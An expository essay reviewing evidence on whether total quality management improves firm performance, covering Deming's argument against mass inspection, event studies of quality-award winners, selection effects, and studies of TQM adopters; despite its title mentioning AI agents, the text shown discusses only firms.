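# Total quality management and firm performance: what the studies found, and what they imply for inspecting the work of AI agents

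## What total quality management claims and how its effects are measured

Total quality management (TQM) is a management approach that combines customer focus, continuous process improvement, employee involvement and decisions based on measurement. Companies in many industries adopted it in the 1980s and 1990s, when Japanese manufacturers that used similar methods were winning customers from American ones. Its advocates promised that it would improve products and that better products would make firms richer. A factory can check whether its products improved by counting defects. It is much harder to tell whether TQM raised profits, because profits change for many reasons and the firms that adopted TQM were not chosen at random.

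### From the control chart to the whole company

The statistical part of TQM is the oldest. In the 1920s the American engineer Walter Shewhart developed the control chart, a graph of a quality characteristic over time, with limits calculated from the process's past record. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025), a paper on modern versions of the chart, describes his core contribution as distinguishing two sources of variation. Common causes are part of the process itself and produce a steady scatter. A special cause is an identifiable disturbance, such as a broken tool. The chart gives reason to look for a special cause only when a point falls outside the limits.

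W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who had worked with Shewhart, applied these methods to American war production. According to the textbook chapter *Deming's 14 Points*, American manufacturers could sell whatever they made after 1945 and saw little need for him. The Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers invited him to Japan in 1950, and the country's main quality award, the Deming Prize, dates from 1951. According to *A Survey of Maturity Models from Nolon to DevOps and Their Applications* (2019), Deming and Joseph Juran, another American quality specialist, both brought the same ideas to Japanese managers and engineers.

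American interest returned when Japanese competition began to hurt American companies. *A Quality Journey* (Hogg and Hogg, 1993) recounts that Xerox had almost the whole copier market in the early 1970s and about 30% of it by the end of the decade. By then, Japanese firms could sell a copier for what Xerox spent to make one. In 1980 the broadcaster NBC showed a documentary that credited Deming with much of Japan's success, and people started calling him. An article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation describes a four-day seminar he gave during the revival, which about 250 executives and engineers paid $795 each to attend. In 1987 Congress created the Baldrige Award, the US national quality award.

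The word "total" refers to a change since Shewhart in who was responsible for quality. Inspectors, and later statisticians on the shop floor, had been responsible for it. TQM extended that responsibility to every department and to top management, and made the customer's view the standard. The National Research Council's *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) describes the original Baldrige framework, which has seven categories. Leadership drives the other six. Four cover processes: information and analysis, quality planning, quality assurance, and human resource management. The last two, customer satisfaction and quality results, are outcomes. Many researchers later used the Baldrige criteria as their working definition of TQM. For example, George Easton and Sherry Jarrell looked for nine features in a firm, including prevention-based improvement in every department, data-driven decisions,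 cross-departmental teams, and close work with suppliers. Reshef's *So, Is It Really TQM?* reproduces their definition.

Kodak, for example, launched its quality programme in 1983 and 1984. Over the next few years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *TQM's Challenge to Management Theory and Practice*, the company trained employees in statistical techniques, held a worldwide quality conference every year, circulated reports of successful improvements and required each manager to draw up a personal improvement project.

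### Deming's case against mass inspection

Deming condensed his teaching into 14 points for managers, which Hunter, in *Deming's 14 Points for Management*, reprints from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. In the third point, Deming tells managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and to remove the need for inspection "on a mass basis" by building quality into the product from the start. Mass inspection here means checking all or most finished output to sort the good from the defective. The anti-inspection doctrine, as Deming and his followers taught it, is the advice to stop depending on this sorting and to improve the process so that fewer defects arise.

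Deming's argument has four steps of unequal strength. The first is that by the time an inspector looks at an item, it has already been made well or badly, and looking does not change it. Deming liked to quote the statistician Harold Dodge, who said, "You can not inspect quality into a product" (reproduced in Hunter's *Inspection is too late*). This is true almost by definition, though a customer who never receives the bad item may not care when the factory noticed it.

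Another argument against relying on inspection is its cost. The firm pays for the material and labour that went into the bad item, pays someone to find it, and pays again to repair or scrap it. Deming compared this to a household where one person burns the toast and another scrapes it, as Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection* records. But prevention also costs money, so the argument holds only where prevention is cheaper, and Deming worked out a rule for when inspection is worth the cost.

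Inspectors also miss things, so some faulty items get past every check and reach the next stage or the customer. *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (Baudin, 2012), a commentary by a manufacturing consultant, attributes these escaped defects to human error and to shared responsibility, since each of several inspectors checking the same item can leave the responsibility to the others. Baudin adds that these problems affect human inspection much more than automatic testing. Properly calibrated test equipment gives consistent results, although somebody still has to program it to test for the right things.

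The argument depends mainly on the claim that sorting out defective items leaves the cause of the defects in place. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, a speech to a conference in New Delhi, supported this claim with a chart of 20 workers who had all done essentially the same operation in the same week. Their output formed one stable process in which 2% of items were defective. The differences between workers were no larger than chance would produce, so blaming the worst of them would have achieved nothing. Only management could lower the 2%, by changing something that affected everyone, such as the raw material, the machine settings, the lighting or the instructions. An inspector at the end of that line would keep throwing out about two items in every hundred for as long as the plant ran. In a passage from *Out of the Crisis* quoted by the Deming Institute,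 Deming later estimated from experience that 94% of troubles belong to the system and 6% to special causes. He did not claim to have measured these shares.

Defects also accumulate across stages. If a product passes through ten operations and each one spoils 2% of what it handles, only about 82% of the output is sound at the end (0.98 to the tenth power), even if the last worker does the job well. Deming concluded that a firm needs quality assurance at every intermediate step. He cautiously suggested paying workers to throw out defective parts that reached them. This is a form of inspection, so he did not oppose all inspection.

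He allowed other exceptions. Nobody knew how to build quality into some products, such as integrated circuits, and a firm may have to check every item where safety is at stake. Hunter adds that inspection data can show whether a process has gone out of control. Baudin's account of the car industry fits this view. Plants never stopped inspecting, but the main purpose of inspection changed from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning about it.

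### How fewer defects are supposed to become profit

Deming claimed in the 1971 speech that greater uniformity, if a firm reaches it by statistical methods, is "inevitably accompanied by economies in manufacture, higher productivity, and greater profit". The University of Auckland's *SAGE Notes*, lecture notes on his teaching, give a small example. A stable process was producing about 11% defective items. Deming suspected that neither the workers nor the inspectors knew exactly which work was acceptable, and the firm wrote clearer definitions. Seven weeks later, the defective share was about 5%, production of good items was up by 6%, and each good item cost less to make. The example has no comparison group and covers a very short period.

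The studies test the following chain of effects. A firm adopts TQM practices and produces fewer defects. Its costs fall because it scraps, repairs and replaces less, and its sales may rise because customers come to prefer its products. Lower costs and higher sales raise profit, which researchers usually measure by return on assets (ROA), operating income divided by total assets. Investors then pay more for the shares. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005), in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, measured the effects on costs and sales separately, using the cost of goods sold as a share of sales for costs, and sales growth and sales relative to assets for sales.

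Each link depends on conditions that the previous one does not guarantee. Suppose a firm has assets of $100 million and operating income of $10 million, so its ROA is 10%, and defects cost it $4 million a year. If it halves its defects and the whole $2 million saving reaches the accounts, ROA rises to 12%. If training and meetings cost $1 million a year, ROA rises only to 11%. If the saving consists of working hours, and the firm keeps the same staff without increasing output, very little of it reaches the accounts. If competitors have improved just as much, price competition may pass the entire gain to customers and leave ROA at 10%. Even when profit rises, the share price may not move, because investors may have expected the rise and already paid for it.

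Accountants had long doubted that quality always pays for itself. They divide the costs of quality into prevention, appraisal (inspection and testing), internal failures and external failures. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a reference work, describes the traditional assumption that some level of effort minimises the total, beyond which further prevention costs more than the failures it avoids. Writers who held that "quality is free" denied that this trade-off exists in practice. The disagreement is about facts, and the answer could well differ between industries.

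Kodak's operations improved considerably, but the rest of the chain did not follow. Its financial results disappointed, and its top managers ended up fighting over restructuring. Kolesar's *Partial Quality Management* mentions press reports of Baldrige and Deming prize winners in severe business difficulties, and notes that Florida Power and Light ended its quality programmes. Such cases refute "inevitably", but they don't show how often the chain holds. Measuring that requires many firms and a way to estimate what each would have earned without TQM.

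### The event study

The usual tool is the event study, a comparison of firms before and after an event, such as an award, with similar firms that did not experience it. Corbett and colleagues give the formula, which in words is:

Expected result = the firm's earlier result + the change in its comparison group

Abnormal performance = actual result − expected result

Suppose a firm's ROA rises from 10% to 14% over the period, while the ROA of its comparison group rises from 10% to 12%. The firm's expected ROA is 10 + (12 − 10) = 12%. Its actual ROA is 14%, so its abnormal performance is 2 percentage points. The other 2 points of its rise are not attributed to TQM, because similar firms gained them too, perhaps from a good year in the industry.

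Abnormal performance is relative to a comparison group. If the firm had fallen from 10% to 9% while the group fell to 7%, its abnormal performance would again be 2 points. A report that adopters "improved" by some number of points may therefore mean only that they declined less than others.

Researchers repeat the calculation for every firm in the sample and test whether the typical result differs from zero. The result depends heavily on the base year and comparison group they choose beforehand. The base year should come before the firm changed anything. Preparing for an ISO 9000 certificate usually takes 6 to 18 months, so Corbett and colleagues set the base year two years before certification; a later one would have included part of any gain in the starting figure. For the comparison group, researchers can match firms by industry, size, earlier ROA or some combination of these, using one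 close match or an average of several. No choice is uniquely right, so a finding that holds under several deserves more trust than one that appears under only one.

### Selection effects

A selection effect is a difference that arises because better firms choose, or are chosen for, a programme, rather than because the programme improves them. The National Research Council points to this problem in a 1991 US General Accounting Office study, which tracked 20 Baldrige finalists and reported improving results. The study did not show whether quality programmes had made those firms successful or successful firms had tended to start them.

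The event-study formula removes constant differences between firms. If a firm always earns 5 points more than its rivals, the 5 points appear in both its earlier and its later result and cancel out. The formula cannot remove a difference that begins at about the same time as TQM. If a new chief executive brings in TQM and also closes two bad factories, the abnormal performance will include the effects of both. Managers may also start a quality programme because they expect good years and have money to spend.

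Matching firms on earlier profit can itself bias the result. Suppose an adopter regularly earns 15% in an industry where most firms earn 10%. Researchers match it with a firm that also earned 15% in the base year, but that firm may well have just had a lucky year. If the comparison firm then drops back to 12% while the adopter stays at 15%, the formula gives 3 points of abnormal performance, although nothing has changed at the adopter. Statisticians call the comparison firm's decline reversion to the mean. Corbett and colleagues checked for it by running the same comparison over the year before the base year, when a comparison firm with a lucky base year would show an unusual rise. This check can reveal that distortion, but an event study can never rule out every unobserved difference between firms.

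### Three stand-ins for TQM

To measure TQM's effects, researchers need to know which firms practise it and since when, and usually they do not. The National Research Council called TQM "not yet a precisely defined construct" in 1997. Hackman and Wageman (1995), in *Total Quality Management*, examined the writings of Deming, Juran and the Japanese engineer Kaoru Ishikawa to assess whether the philosophy was coherent and distinctive. A company may announce a quality programme in its annual report that consists only of posters, or run a thorough one without calling it TQM. Researchers have therefore relied on awards, interviews or surveys, and certificates.

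Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?*, treated winning a quality award as a sign that a firm had put TQM into effect. An award has a date, and someone outside the firm has judged the programme. But the Baldrige categories include quality results and customer satisfaction, so judges who apply such criteria favour firms that are already doing well. The sample of winners also excludes firms that tried TQM and gave up. Both problems can exaggerate the effect of TQM, but some of the comparison firms may practise TQM without having won an award, which makes the measured difference smaller.

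Researchers can also identify firms that use TQM by asking them directly, without relying on prizes. Easton and Jarrell (1998), in *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance*, studied 108 firms that began TQM between 1981 and 1991, and could separate more advanced programmes from less advanced ones. They learned about practices from the firms but took results from accounts and share prices. This is much more reliable than a survey in which the same manager reports both the programme and its benefits, though a manager who knows that profits rose may still remember the programme as more serious than it was.

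Certificates are the easiest sign of quality management to count, because a firm either holds one or doesn't, and each has a date. Outside auditors certify organisations against ISO 9001, one of the ISO 9000 family of quality management standards. The basic idea is that well-defined, documented procedures make output more consistent. A certified firm has to measure quality constantly and correct the causes of defects when they occur, but it need not be especially good at satisfying customers or improving year after year, which are central to TQM and to the Baldrige criteria. A certificate also doesn't show how seriously a firm takes its procedures, and Corbett and colleagues mention firms that do the minimum needed to pass the audit. Because certificates go to individual sites and accounts cover the whole company, a large manufacturer could transform its one certified plant and show almost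 no change in ROA.

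## Firms that won quality awards

The best-known evidence that TQM improves financial performance comes from two business professors, Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, they began their research in 1991, after Singhal noticed that a company's shares had risen on the day it won a prestigious quality award, even though the Dow Jones average fell substantially. Over the next ten years they ran several event studies of award winners. The winners' advantage was larger when measured over longer periods, but there were also more possible explanations for it besides TQM.

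### The share price on the day of the award

If investors think TQM raises profits, a firm's share price should rise as soon as they learn that it has an effective programme. Hendricks and Singhal (1996), in *Quality Awards and the Market Value of the Firm*, tested this with 91 award announcements. They compared each firm's share return on the day of the announcement with the return a statistical model predicted. The average difference, called the abnormal return, was between 0.59% and 0.67%, depending on the model. It was higher for smaller firms (1.16% to 1.26%) and for firms that won awards from independent bodies, such as the Baldrige Award (1.31% to 1.65%).

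For a company worth $1 billion, a rise of 0.6% is $6 million. Hendricks and Singhal treat such figures as a lower bound on the value of the quality programme, because investors may already have known that the firm was well run, in which case the share price included most of the benefit before the award. The winners' shares also became less sensitive to market movements after the announcement. Investors usually pay more for a less risky share, so part of the rise may reflect lower risk rather than higher expected profit.

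Adams, McQueen and Seawright (1999), in *Revisiting the Stock Price Impact of Quality Awards*, re-examined the announcements and found a much smaller stock price reaction. Among Baldrige winners the reaction was only marginally significant, and four companies accounted for it. Only half of the winners had a positive abnormal return, about what one would expect if the award had no effect. There was no significant reaction to state awards or to the most recent announcements, from 1992 to 1997. Adams and colleagues did not conclude that TQM is worthless to shareholders, because they thought the rewards could come long before or long after the award.

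That seems right, and it limits what either paper can show. A one-day price change measures what investors learned and believed that day. They could have overestimated or underestimated TQM, so the firms' later financial accounts are better evidence.

### Profits, sales and costs

*Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) used company accounts to compare 463 award winners with control firms over ten years, from six years before the first award to three years after it. The main measure was operating income before depreciation. The study reports that the winners' operating income grew by 107% more than that of the controls on average, and their sales by 64% more. These are apparently differences between two growth rates, so a winner whose income rose by 150% would be 107 percentage points ahead of a control firm whose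 income rose by 43%.

The medians are much lower, at 48% for operating income and 24% for sales. When an average is more than twice the median, it is usually because a minority of firms had very large gains. The medians better describe how a typical winner did, and they are still large.

The same professors later wrote a report for managers on nearly 600 winners of awards from about 140 organisations. Three quarters of the winners were manufacturers, and the awards ranged from the Baldrige to the prizes that large carmakers give their suppliers. According to Quality Digest, the professors assumed that a firm had an effective programme in place one year before its first award, because judging takes time. They treated the five years before that point as the implementation period and the five years after it as the post-implementation period. The winners' financial performance did not differ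 significantly from that of control firms of similar size in similar industries during implementation, but it did afterwards. *TQM, Six Sigma & Lean; Do The Shareholders Benefit?*, a summary of the report by the consultancy Strategos, adds figures for two measures of profitability.

| Average change over the five post-implementation years | Award winners | Control firms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | +91% | +43% |
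| Sales | +69% | +32% |
| Total assets | +79% | +37% |
| Employees | +23% | +7% |
| Operating income relative to sales | +8% | none |
| Operating income relative to assets (ROA) | +9% | +6% |

The last row matters as much as the first, which made the study famous. The winners' income and assets both grew twice as much as the controls' did. If both kinds of firm started with an ROA of 10%, the winners would have ended at about 10.9% and the controls at about 10.6%. The winners became much bigger but only slightly more profitable per dollar of assets. Such growth is still worth having if the new business earns more than the capital costs, but it differs from the improvement Deming described, in which a firm makes more money from the same plant because it wastes less.

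The evidence on costs fits this reading. In the 1997 study, Hendricks and Singhal found strong evidence that winners had higher operating income, reasonably strong evidence that their sales grew faster, and only weak evidence that they controlled costs better. If the gains had come mainly from fewer defects, the evidence for better cost control should have been the strongest. Better products may have brought in customers while the savings on scrap stayed small, or the firms may have spent the savings on training and new staff. Company-wide accounts cannot separate these possibilities.

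Capital spending could also explain the winners' results. The study found that, before they won, the winners had increased their capital spending more than the control firms had. A company that invests in new plants and machines will usually have higher sales and operating income a few years later, with or without TQM. The study measured income before depreciation, so the cost of the new machines doesn't reduce it. Perhaps the quality programmes made the investment worthwhile, or perhaps managers who expected good years spent money on both machines and quality programmes.

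### Ten years of share returns

*The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs* (Hendricks and Singhal, 2001) compared the share prices of about 600 award winners with those of several control groups over the same two periods. During the five years of implementation, the winners' shares did no better or worse than those of the controls. Over the next five years, they did better by an average of 38% to 46%, depending on the control group. This range is narrow, so the result does not rely on one particular choice of comparison firms.

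The advantage was a little smaller against the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to Strategos, the winners gained 114%, while the same money in the index gained 80%. The professors valued this difference at $669 million for the average firm. Most of it came in the later years, with the winners beating the index by 5% in the third year of the period, 7% in the fourth and 12% in the fifth.

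Singhal told Quality Digest that flat performance during implementation was "good news". He had expected performance to worsen while firms paid for training and reorganisation, and he suggested that early, easy improvements may have covered those costs. A manager could find the same result discouraging, because even firms that did TQM well enough to win a prize had no measurable gains to show shareholders for about five years.

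The flat years also support the case for TQM, because they suggest that judges weren't simply choosing firms that were already pulling ahead. If they had been, the winners' shares should have beaten the controls before the award, and in this sample they didn't. The "after" period included the year before the award, which could have let some of this selection effect back in, but the extra returns came too late for that to explain them.

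The timing of the returns raises a different problem. If effective TQM makes a firm's shares worth about 40% more, and an award shows which firms have it, investors should push the price up when they hear the news. But in the announcement study they added only about 0.6%. Investors may have been very slow to understand what TQM was worth, since the business press was calling it a failed fad for much of the 1990s. Or the later returns may have come from something else, such as new products, lucky markets or risks that the control firms did not share. A return measured four years after an award reflects more of these other influences than one measured at the announcement.

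### Which winners gained most

The report for managers also divides the winners into groups. The table shows how many percentage points more each group's operating income and sales grew than those of its control firms over the post-implementation period. Strategos gives all the figures, and Quality Digest also gives those for size and type of award.

| Group of winners | Extra growth in operating income | Extra growth in sales |
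|---|---|---|
| Independent awards (national and state) | 73 | 39 |
| Customers' awards to suppliers | 33 | 23 |
| Smaller firms (assets below $600 million) | 63 | 39 |
| Larger firms | 22 | 20 |
| Low capital intensity | 65 | 33 |
| High capital intensity | 21 | 25 |
| Focused firms | 56 | 39 |
| Diversified firms | 30 | 20 |

The professors gave a reason for each difference. Smaller firms have fewer layers of management, and their departments already work together, so they have less to change when they adopt TQM. Firms that rely more on people than on machines have more that trained and involved employees can improve. The units of a focused firm resemble each other, so it can copy what worked in one to the others. Independent awards have stricter criteria and outside examiners, so their winners probably had more mature programmes.

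The professors could have explained the opposite results just as plausibly. Many managers had expected small firms to gain less because they could not afford implementation. The groups must also overlap, since small firms are more likely to be focused, so the four comparisons may all reflect one underlying difference. Small firms can also double their income more easily than large ones, although comparing them with controls of similar size should remove much of this effect.

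The difference between types of award matters most for the argument because two theories predict it. If TQM causes the gains, winners of stricter awards should gain more, because those awards go to better programmes. The gains could instead come from selection, with stricter judges picking better firms that would go on to do better whatever they think about quality.

### Whether the winners were ahead before they won

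York and Miree (2004), in *Causation or Covariation*, studied this question using 20 Baldrige winners and 131 winners of state awards. For some firms, they had accounts from 16 years before the award to 14 years after it. They used three sets of financial measures, including those used by Hendricks and Singhal, so that the result would not depend on the choice of measures. The winners did significantly better than the comparison firms after the award, but they had also done better before it. York and Miree concluded that successful firms may be more likely to adopt TQM, and that the link between TQM and performance need not be causal.

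This weakens the case for TQM but doesn't refute it. Hendricks and Singhal compared changes in performance, so a steady lead would not affect their results. But York and Miree showed that the awards went to unusually good companies, which may have had good managers, strong products or loyal customers that would also have helped them grow faster in later years. A control group chosen by size and industry would not account for those advantages.

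Evidence from Taiwan contradicts the American result more strongly. The Taiwanese government has given a National Quality Award since 1990, with criteria similar to those of the Baldrige. *The Influence of Taiwan National Quality Award for Company Financial Performances*, a master's thesis by 李 (2012), follows the method of the American studies but uses shorter periods. The implementation period runs from four years before the award to one year before it, and the later period runs from then until three years after the award. The thesis compares each winner's shares with those of one similar firm. In one comparison, 李 matched firms by industry and market value, and in another also by the ratio of share price to book value, which shows how optimistic investors are about a firm.

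During implementation, the winners' shares rose by 134% on average and those of the comparison firms by 96%, a significant difference of 38 percentage points. Under the second matching method, the difference was 23 points and not significant. In the later period, the winners were 19 points ahead under one method and 19 points behind under the other, and neither difference was significant. Relative to firms that had started with a similar ROA, the winners' ROA rose by 3.7 percentage points during implementation and fell by half a point afterwards. Only the rise was significant.

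So in Taiwan the gains came before the award and then stopped, whereas in the United States they came only afterwards. The Taiwanese pattern would fit judges rewarding firms that have recently done well. The award's scoring encourages this by giving 250 of its 1,000 points to business results, which include financial performance. The pattern would also fit a TQM programme that improves performance quickly and then produces no further gains.

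The sample is too small to show which of these explanations is right, or to overturn a study of hundreds of firms. Only 30 listed companies had won the award, and many had not been listed long enough, so most of the tests rest on between 7 and 20 firms, and the share comparisons over the two longer periods on nine or ten. 李 also removed extreme values before testing, because a single one can decide the result with so few firms. The thesis does show how much can depend on the choice of comparison firm, since the 38-point gain was no longer statistically significant when 李 matched the firms more closely.

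### The Baldrige share index

The US government also made a financial argument for the award. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency in the Department of Commerce that runs the Baldrige programme, calculated the return on a hypothetical $1,000 investment in each publicly traded winner, made on the first business day of April in the year of the award. By October 1994 the winners had returned 92%, compared with 33% for the S&P 500. The department put the result into press releases and declared that the "Baldrige Index is a winner".

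In *A Baldrige Portfolio*, Helmuth and Lee redid the NIST calculation and got similar returns for the winners, 99%, against 57% for the S&P 500. Then they replaced the S&P 500 with the index of the Nasdaq exchange, where some of the winners traded. That index returned 95%, which left the winners with almost no advantage. Helmuth and Lee take this as a sign that the NIST calculation had ignored risk. The adjustment is crude, because the Nasdaq is a poor match for winners such as General Motors, IBM and Xerox, but it does show that the winners' advantage depended on which index they were compared with.

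Their table of individual returns is more damaging than the change of index. Of the 12 holdings, Solectron, an electronics manufacturer, had returned 527% and Motorola 373%. The other ten had returned about 20% on average, less than NIST's own figure for the S&P 500. Westinghouse had lost half its value and IBM a third. Although the 12 did well as a group, an investor who bought only one of them would probably have done worse than the index.

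Several of the awards had also gone to single divisions of much larger companies. General Motors was in the portfolio because of Cadillac, Westinghouse because of a unit that made nuclear fuel, and AT&T was in it twice because two of its divisions won in the same year. The share price of General Motors depends on a great deal besides the quality of Cadillacs, so its gains and losses are weak evidence about TQM. The purchase date was also unrealistic, because applications for the award are confidential and nobody outside the programme could have known in April which firms would win later that year.

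Helmuth and Lee then extended the period to July 1998 and added the newer winners. Over this period the portfolio returned 209%, the S&P 500 350% and the Nasdaq 424%. They concluded that a longer horizon alone removed the winners' advantage. This conclusion is also flawed, because the 350% appears to be the whole rise of the S&P 500 since April 1988, and only two of the 18 holdings with a return in the table date from 1988. The imaginary investor bought the other 16 later, after part of that rise had happened. An index return matched to the purchase dates would be far lower, and the winners may still have been ahead of it. However, their average would again have depended on one firm, because Solectron had returned about 2,000% and the other 17 holdings about 124% on average.

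In the last and most careful part of their paper, Helmuth and Lee compared 19 winners with firms from the same industry, matching them on market value, total assets or the ratio of market to book value. In the 12 months before the announcement, the median winner was ahead by 9% to 21%, depending on the match. In the 12 months after it, the median winner was slightly behind. None of the differences was statistically significant. The lead before the award resembles the Taiwanese result, and it too could mean either that judges chose firms that were having a good year or that investors noticed real improvements before the award was announced.

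Helmuth and Lee's result is weaker evidence against TQM than it seems. Three years after the award, the 12 winners with enough data were ahead of their comparison firms by 42% to 45% on average, about the same as in the large study of 2001. This difference was not statistically significant because there were few firms and their results varied enormously. The medians ranged from 21% ahead to 6% behind. A sample this small could not have confirmed even a real effect of 40%. Helmuth and Lee say that their results do not settle whether "quality pays", but they did show that the government should not have been advertising a share portfolio based on the results of a dozen companies.

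By 2012, people were questioning whether the Baldrige programme should exist. In *Financial performance of Baldrige Award winners*, Jacob, Madu and Tang (2012) found mixed evidence, with some signs that winners gain market value. They wrote that abolishing the programme would be "a terrible mistake".

### The Wallace Company

Critics of TQM countered the index with the case of the Wallace Company, a Houston distributor of pipes and valves that won the Baldrige Award in 1990 and filed for bankruptcy protection within two years. It became the standard example of a firm that achieved quality and still failed.

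Wallace's bankruptcy shows that an award does not guarantee survival, but it shows very little about whether TQM helps. We cannot tell from it whether the quality programme cost too much, whether customers stopped buying for unrelated reasons, or whether Wallace would have failed sooner without the programme. Some failures are also to be expected in any group of companies. By the end of 1992, 17 businesses had won the award. If each had only a 2% chance of going bankrupt soon afterwards, the chance that at least one would do so was about 29% (1 minus 0.98 to the 17th power). A winner could therefore have gone bankrupt even if TQM had halved the risk for every one of them.

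*A Performance Assessment of the US Baldrige Quality Award Winners* (Wisner and Eakins, 1994) examined all 17 winners. They had improved their operations substantially while introducing their quality programmes, but financial success had not always followed. Kodak showed the same gap between operational improvement and financial success. These findings make Wallace look like an extreme case of a fairly common problem, although we cannot tell how common without a good comparison group.

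Iaquinto (1999), in *Can winners be losers?*, studied large Japanese manufacturers that had won the Deming Prize. He warns that competing for such awards can itself hurt performance, because firms may strain their resources or neglect the rest of the business. Long experience with TQM before entering may reduce the danger. If he is right, award winners are a slightly unfair test of TQM, because some firms' results reflect the strain of competing as well as the effects of the quality programme.

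Wallace, the best-known failure among the Baldrige winners, is missing from all of the averages of share returns because it was privately owned and had no share price. Helmuth and Lee had to leave out all the private winners, and Hendricks and Singhal also restricted their work to publicly traded firms.

### What a firm should expect when it starts

Enthusiasts have drawn much stronger conclusions from these studies than the design allows. Snyder (2018) wrote *The Holy Grail?* for the organisation behind the Shingo Prize, another quality award. He had been looking for proof that lean production, a relative of TQM, makes companies more profitable. He decided that Hendricks and Singhal's work provided it, and he recommended showing their data to sceptical executives.

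Those executives would be deciding whether to start a programme, but the studies cover firms that started one, kept it going for years and did it well enough to convince award judges. The sample leaves out firms that gave up, firms that kept going without much success, and firms that applied for an award and lost.

Suppose that 100 firms begin TQM. Ten of them win an award and end up 40% ahead of similar companies. The other 90 spend money on training and meetings, change little and end up 2% behind. An accurate study of the winners will report a gain of 40%, but the average result for a firm that starts is only 2.2% (10 times 40, minus 90 times 2, divided by 100). The number of firms without awards and their results are invented here, and the real figures could be more or less favorable. A study of winners contains no information about those firms, so an executive can't use it to judge whether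 40% or 2.2% is closer to the true average for firms that start.

Selection could make even that average too favourable, because better firms might have gained part of the 40% without TQM.

Hendricks and Singhal told Quality Digest that most firms claim to have implemented TQM but few have done so effectively. They said TQM works when firms apply it correctly, and advised companies to allow two or three years to build it in and another two to see results. This advice is sensible, but it is of limited use to someone who cannot know in advance whether a firm will be one of the few that apply TQM effectively. It can also be used to explain away bad results, because any firm that fails to profit can be said to have applied TQM badly. To avoid this, researchers have to decide which firms count as adopters before they look at profits, and include firms that were never contenders for an award, as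 Easton and Jarrell tried to do.

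## Firms that adopted TQM, with or without an award

Most firms that start a quality programme never win a prize for it. Easton and Jarrell therefore studied 108 firms that had adopted TQM, whether or not they had won an award, and found that these firms performed better than estimates of how they would have done without it. In well over a hundred published surveys, other researchers have asked managers which parts of TQM matter most. Such surveys are cheap to run, but their results depend heavily on who answers them.

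### Which firms counted as adopters

Kolesar warned in 1995 of a serious gap between what companies espoused as TQM and what they implemented. This gap makes the effect of TQM look smaller in any study of adopters. Suppose real programmes raise ROA by 2 percentage points, but half of the supposed adopters have TQM in name only. The sample's average gain will be 1 point, and a researcher may conclude that TQM barely works.

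Easton and Jarrell interviewed managers to find out what each firm was actually doing, and compared the answers with their nine demanding criteria. A firm has to define and manage its work as a set of processes, in product development and office work as well as in the factory. It has to reduce defects, waste and the time each process takes. Information from customers has to reach the people who design new products, and senior managers have to regard the effort as critical to competing.

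Reshef asks whether a firm should do all of this before it can claim to have implemented TQM. If so, there would probably be few firms left to study. Easton and Jarrell required only that a firm substantially address the criteria. They also measured how extensively each firm used TQM, as Rosett and Rosett (1999) note in *Characteristics of TQM*.

Such a broad definition makes the result harder to interpret. A firm that meets it has probably changed its training, supplier relations, product development and reporting within a few years. Preventing defects is only one part of one of the nine criteria. If these firms did well, that is evidence for the whole package, but only indirect evidence for Deming's advice about inspection.

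### Profits, share returns and layoffs

The adopters did better than the benchmark on both accounting measures and share returns. The improvement was consistently stronger in firms with more advanced TQM systems.

The agreement between the two kinds of measure helps because they have different weaknesses. Managers can raise a year's profit by postponing maintenance or cutting research, but investors may notice and refuse to pay more for the shares. Investors' enthusiasm for a new management method can raise share prices, but it doesn't change a firm's operating income.

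The stronger result in advanced programmes also supports the case for TQM, because the depth of the programme should not have mattered much if managers had only announced TQM when they expected good years. But success can also make a programme more advanced. For example, two firms might start TQM in 1985. One has a product that happens to sell well and keeps paying for training, while the other loses its largest customer and cuts the training budget. A few years later the first has an advanced programme and high profits, and the second has neither, even if TQM did nothing for either firm.

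Layoffs could also have explained the adopters' gains. A company that closes plants and dismisses workers can raise its ROA for a while, because it earns a similar income with fewer assets and a smaller payroll. If TQM adopters had cut more jobs than other firms, the effect of the cuts would have looked like an effect of TQM in a simple comparison. Easton and Jarrell examined this possibility, and their data did not support it. Layoffs also don't explain the results of Hendricks and Singhal's award winners well, since those firms added staff faster than their control firms did. Other changes made at the same time could still account for part of the adopters' gains.

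### What a study of adopters still misses

Studying adopters avoids two problems with studying award winners. No judge decided which firms entered the sample, so good business results did not help a firm get in. The comparison can also begin when a firm starts TQM, whereas researchers who study award winners have to guess the start from the date of the prize.

Researchers who interview managers years later can still miss the firms that gave up TQM, because programmes that lasted are easier to find. A company that tried TQM in 1984 and dropped it in 1987 may have nobody left who remembers the programme, or may no longer exist.

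Rosett and Rosett's own study shows how quickly firms drop out of this kind of research. They wanted to interview employees of 56 firms whose teams had been winners or finalists between 1992 and 1998 in the Quality Cup, a competition run by the Rochester Institute of Technology and the newspaper USA Today. Only 26 firms agreed, and the researchers had time to visit 15. Of the firms that did not agree, some had changed owners, some no longer employed the contact person, and some never replied. Rosett and Rosett thought their findings applied to at least half of the 56 firms and might not apply to the rest. Firms with abandoned programmes from the early 1980s would be much harder to trace than these successful firms, which had entered a competition a few years earlier at most.

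Leaving out such firms probably makes TQM look better than it was, because firms are more likely to drop a programme that disappoints them. The bias should be smaller than in the award studies, which also leave out every firm that kept its programme but won no award. Easton and Jarrell's result is therefore a better guide for an executive considering a programme, though it is probably still somewhat optimistic.

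### What the adopters did

Accounts and share prices don't show what employees do differently under TQM. Rosett and Rosett spoke to 75 people at their 15 firms, from senior executives to front-line workers. They wanted to know whether the gains came from giving employees more authority over their daily work or from putting them in teams to solve particular problems. Problem-solving teams were about twice as common.

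Rosett and Rosett attribute the difference to cost. Employees given more authority may use it for personal benefit, so the firm has to monitor them more, and managers who lose authority may resist. A problem-solving team mostly requires some training and working time. Its members study one problem and propose a solution, and a manager usually decides whether to adopt it.

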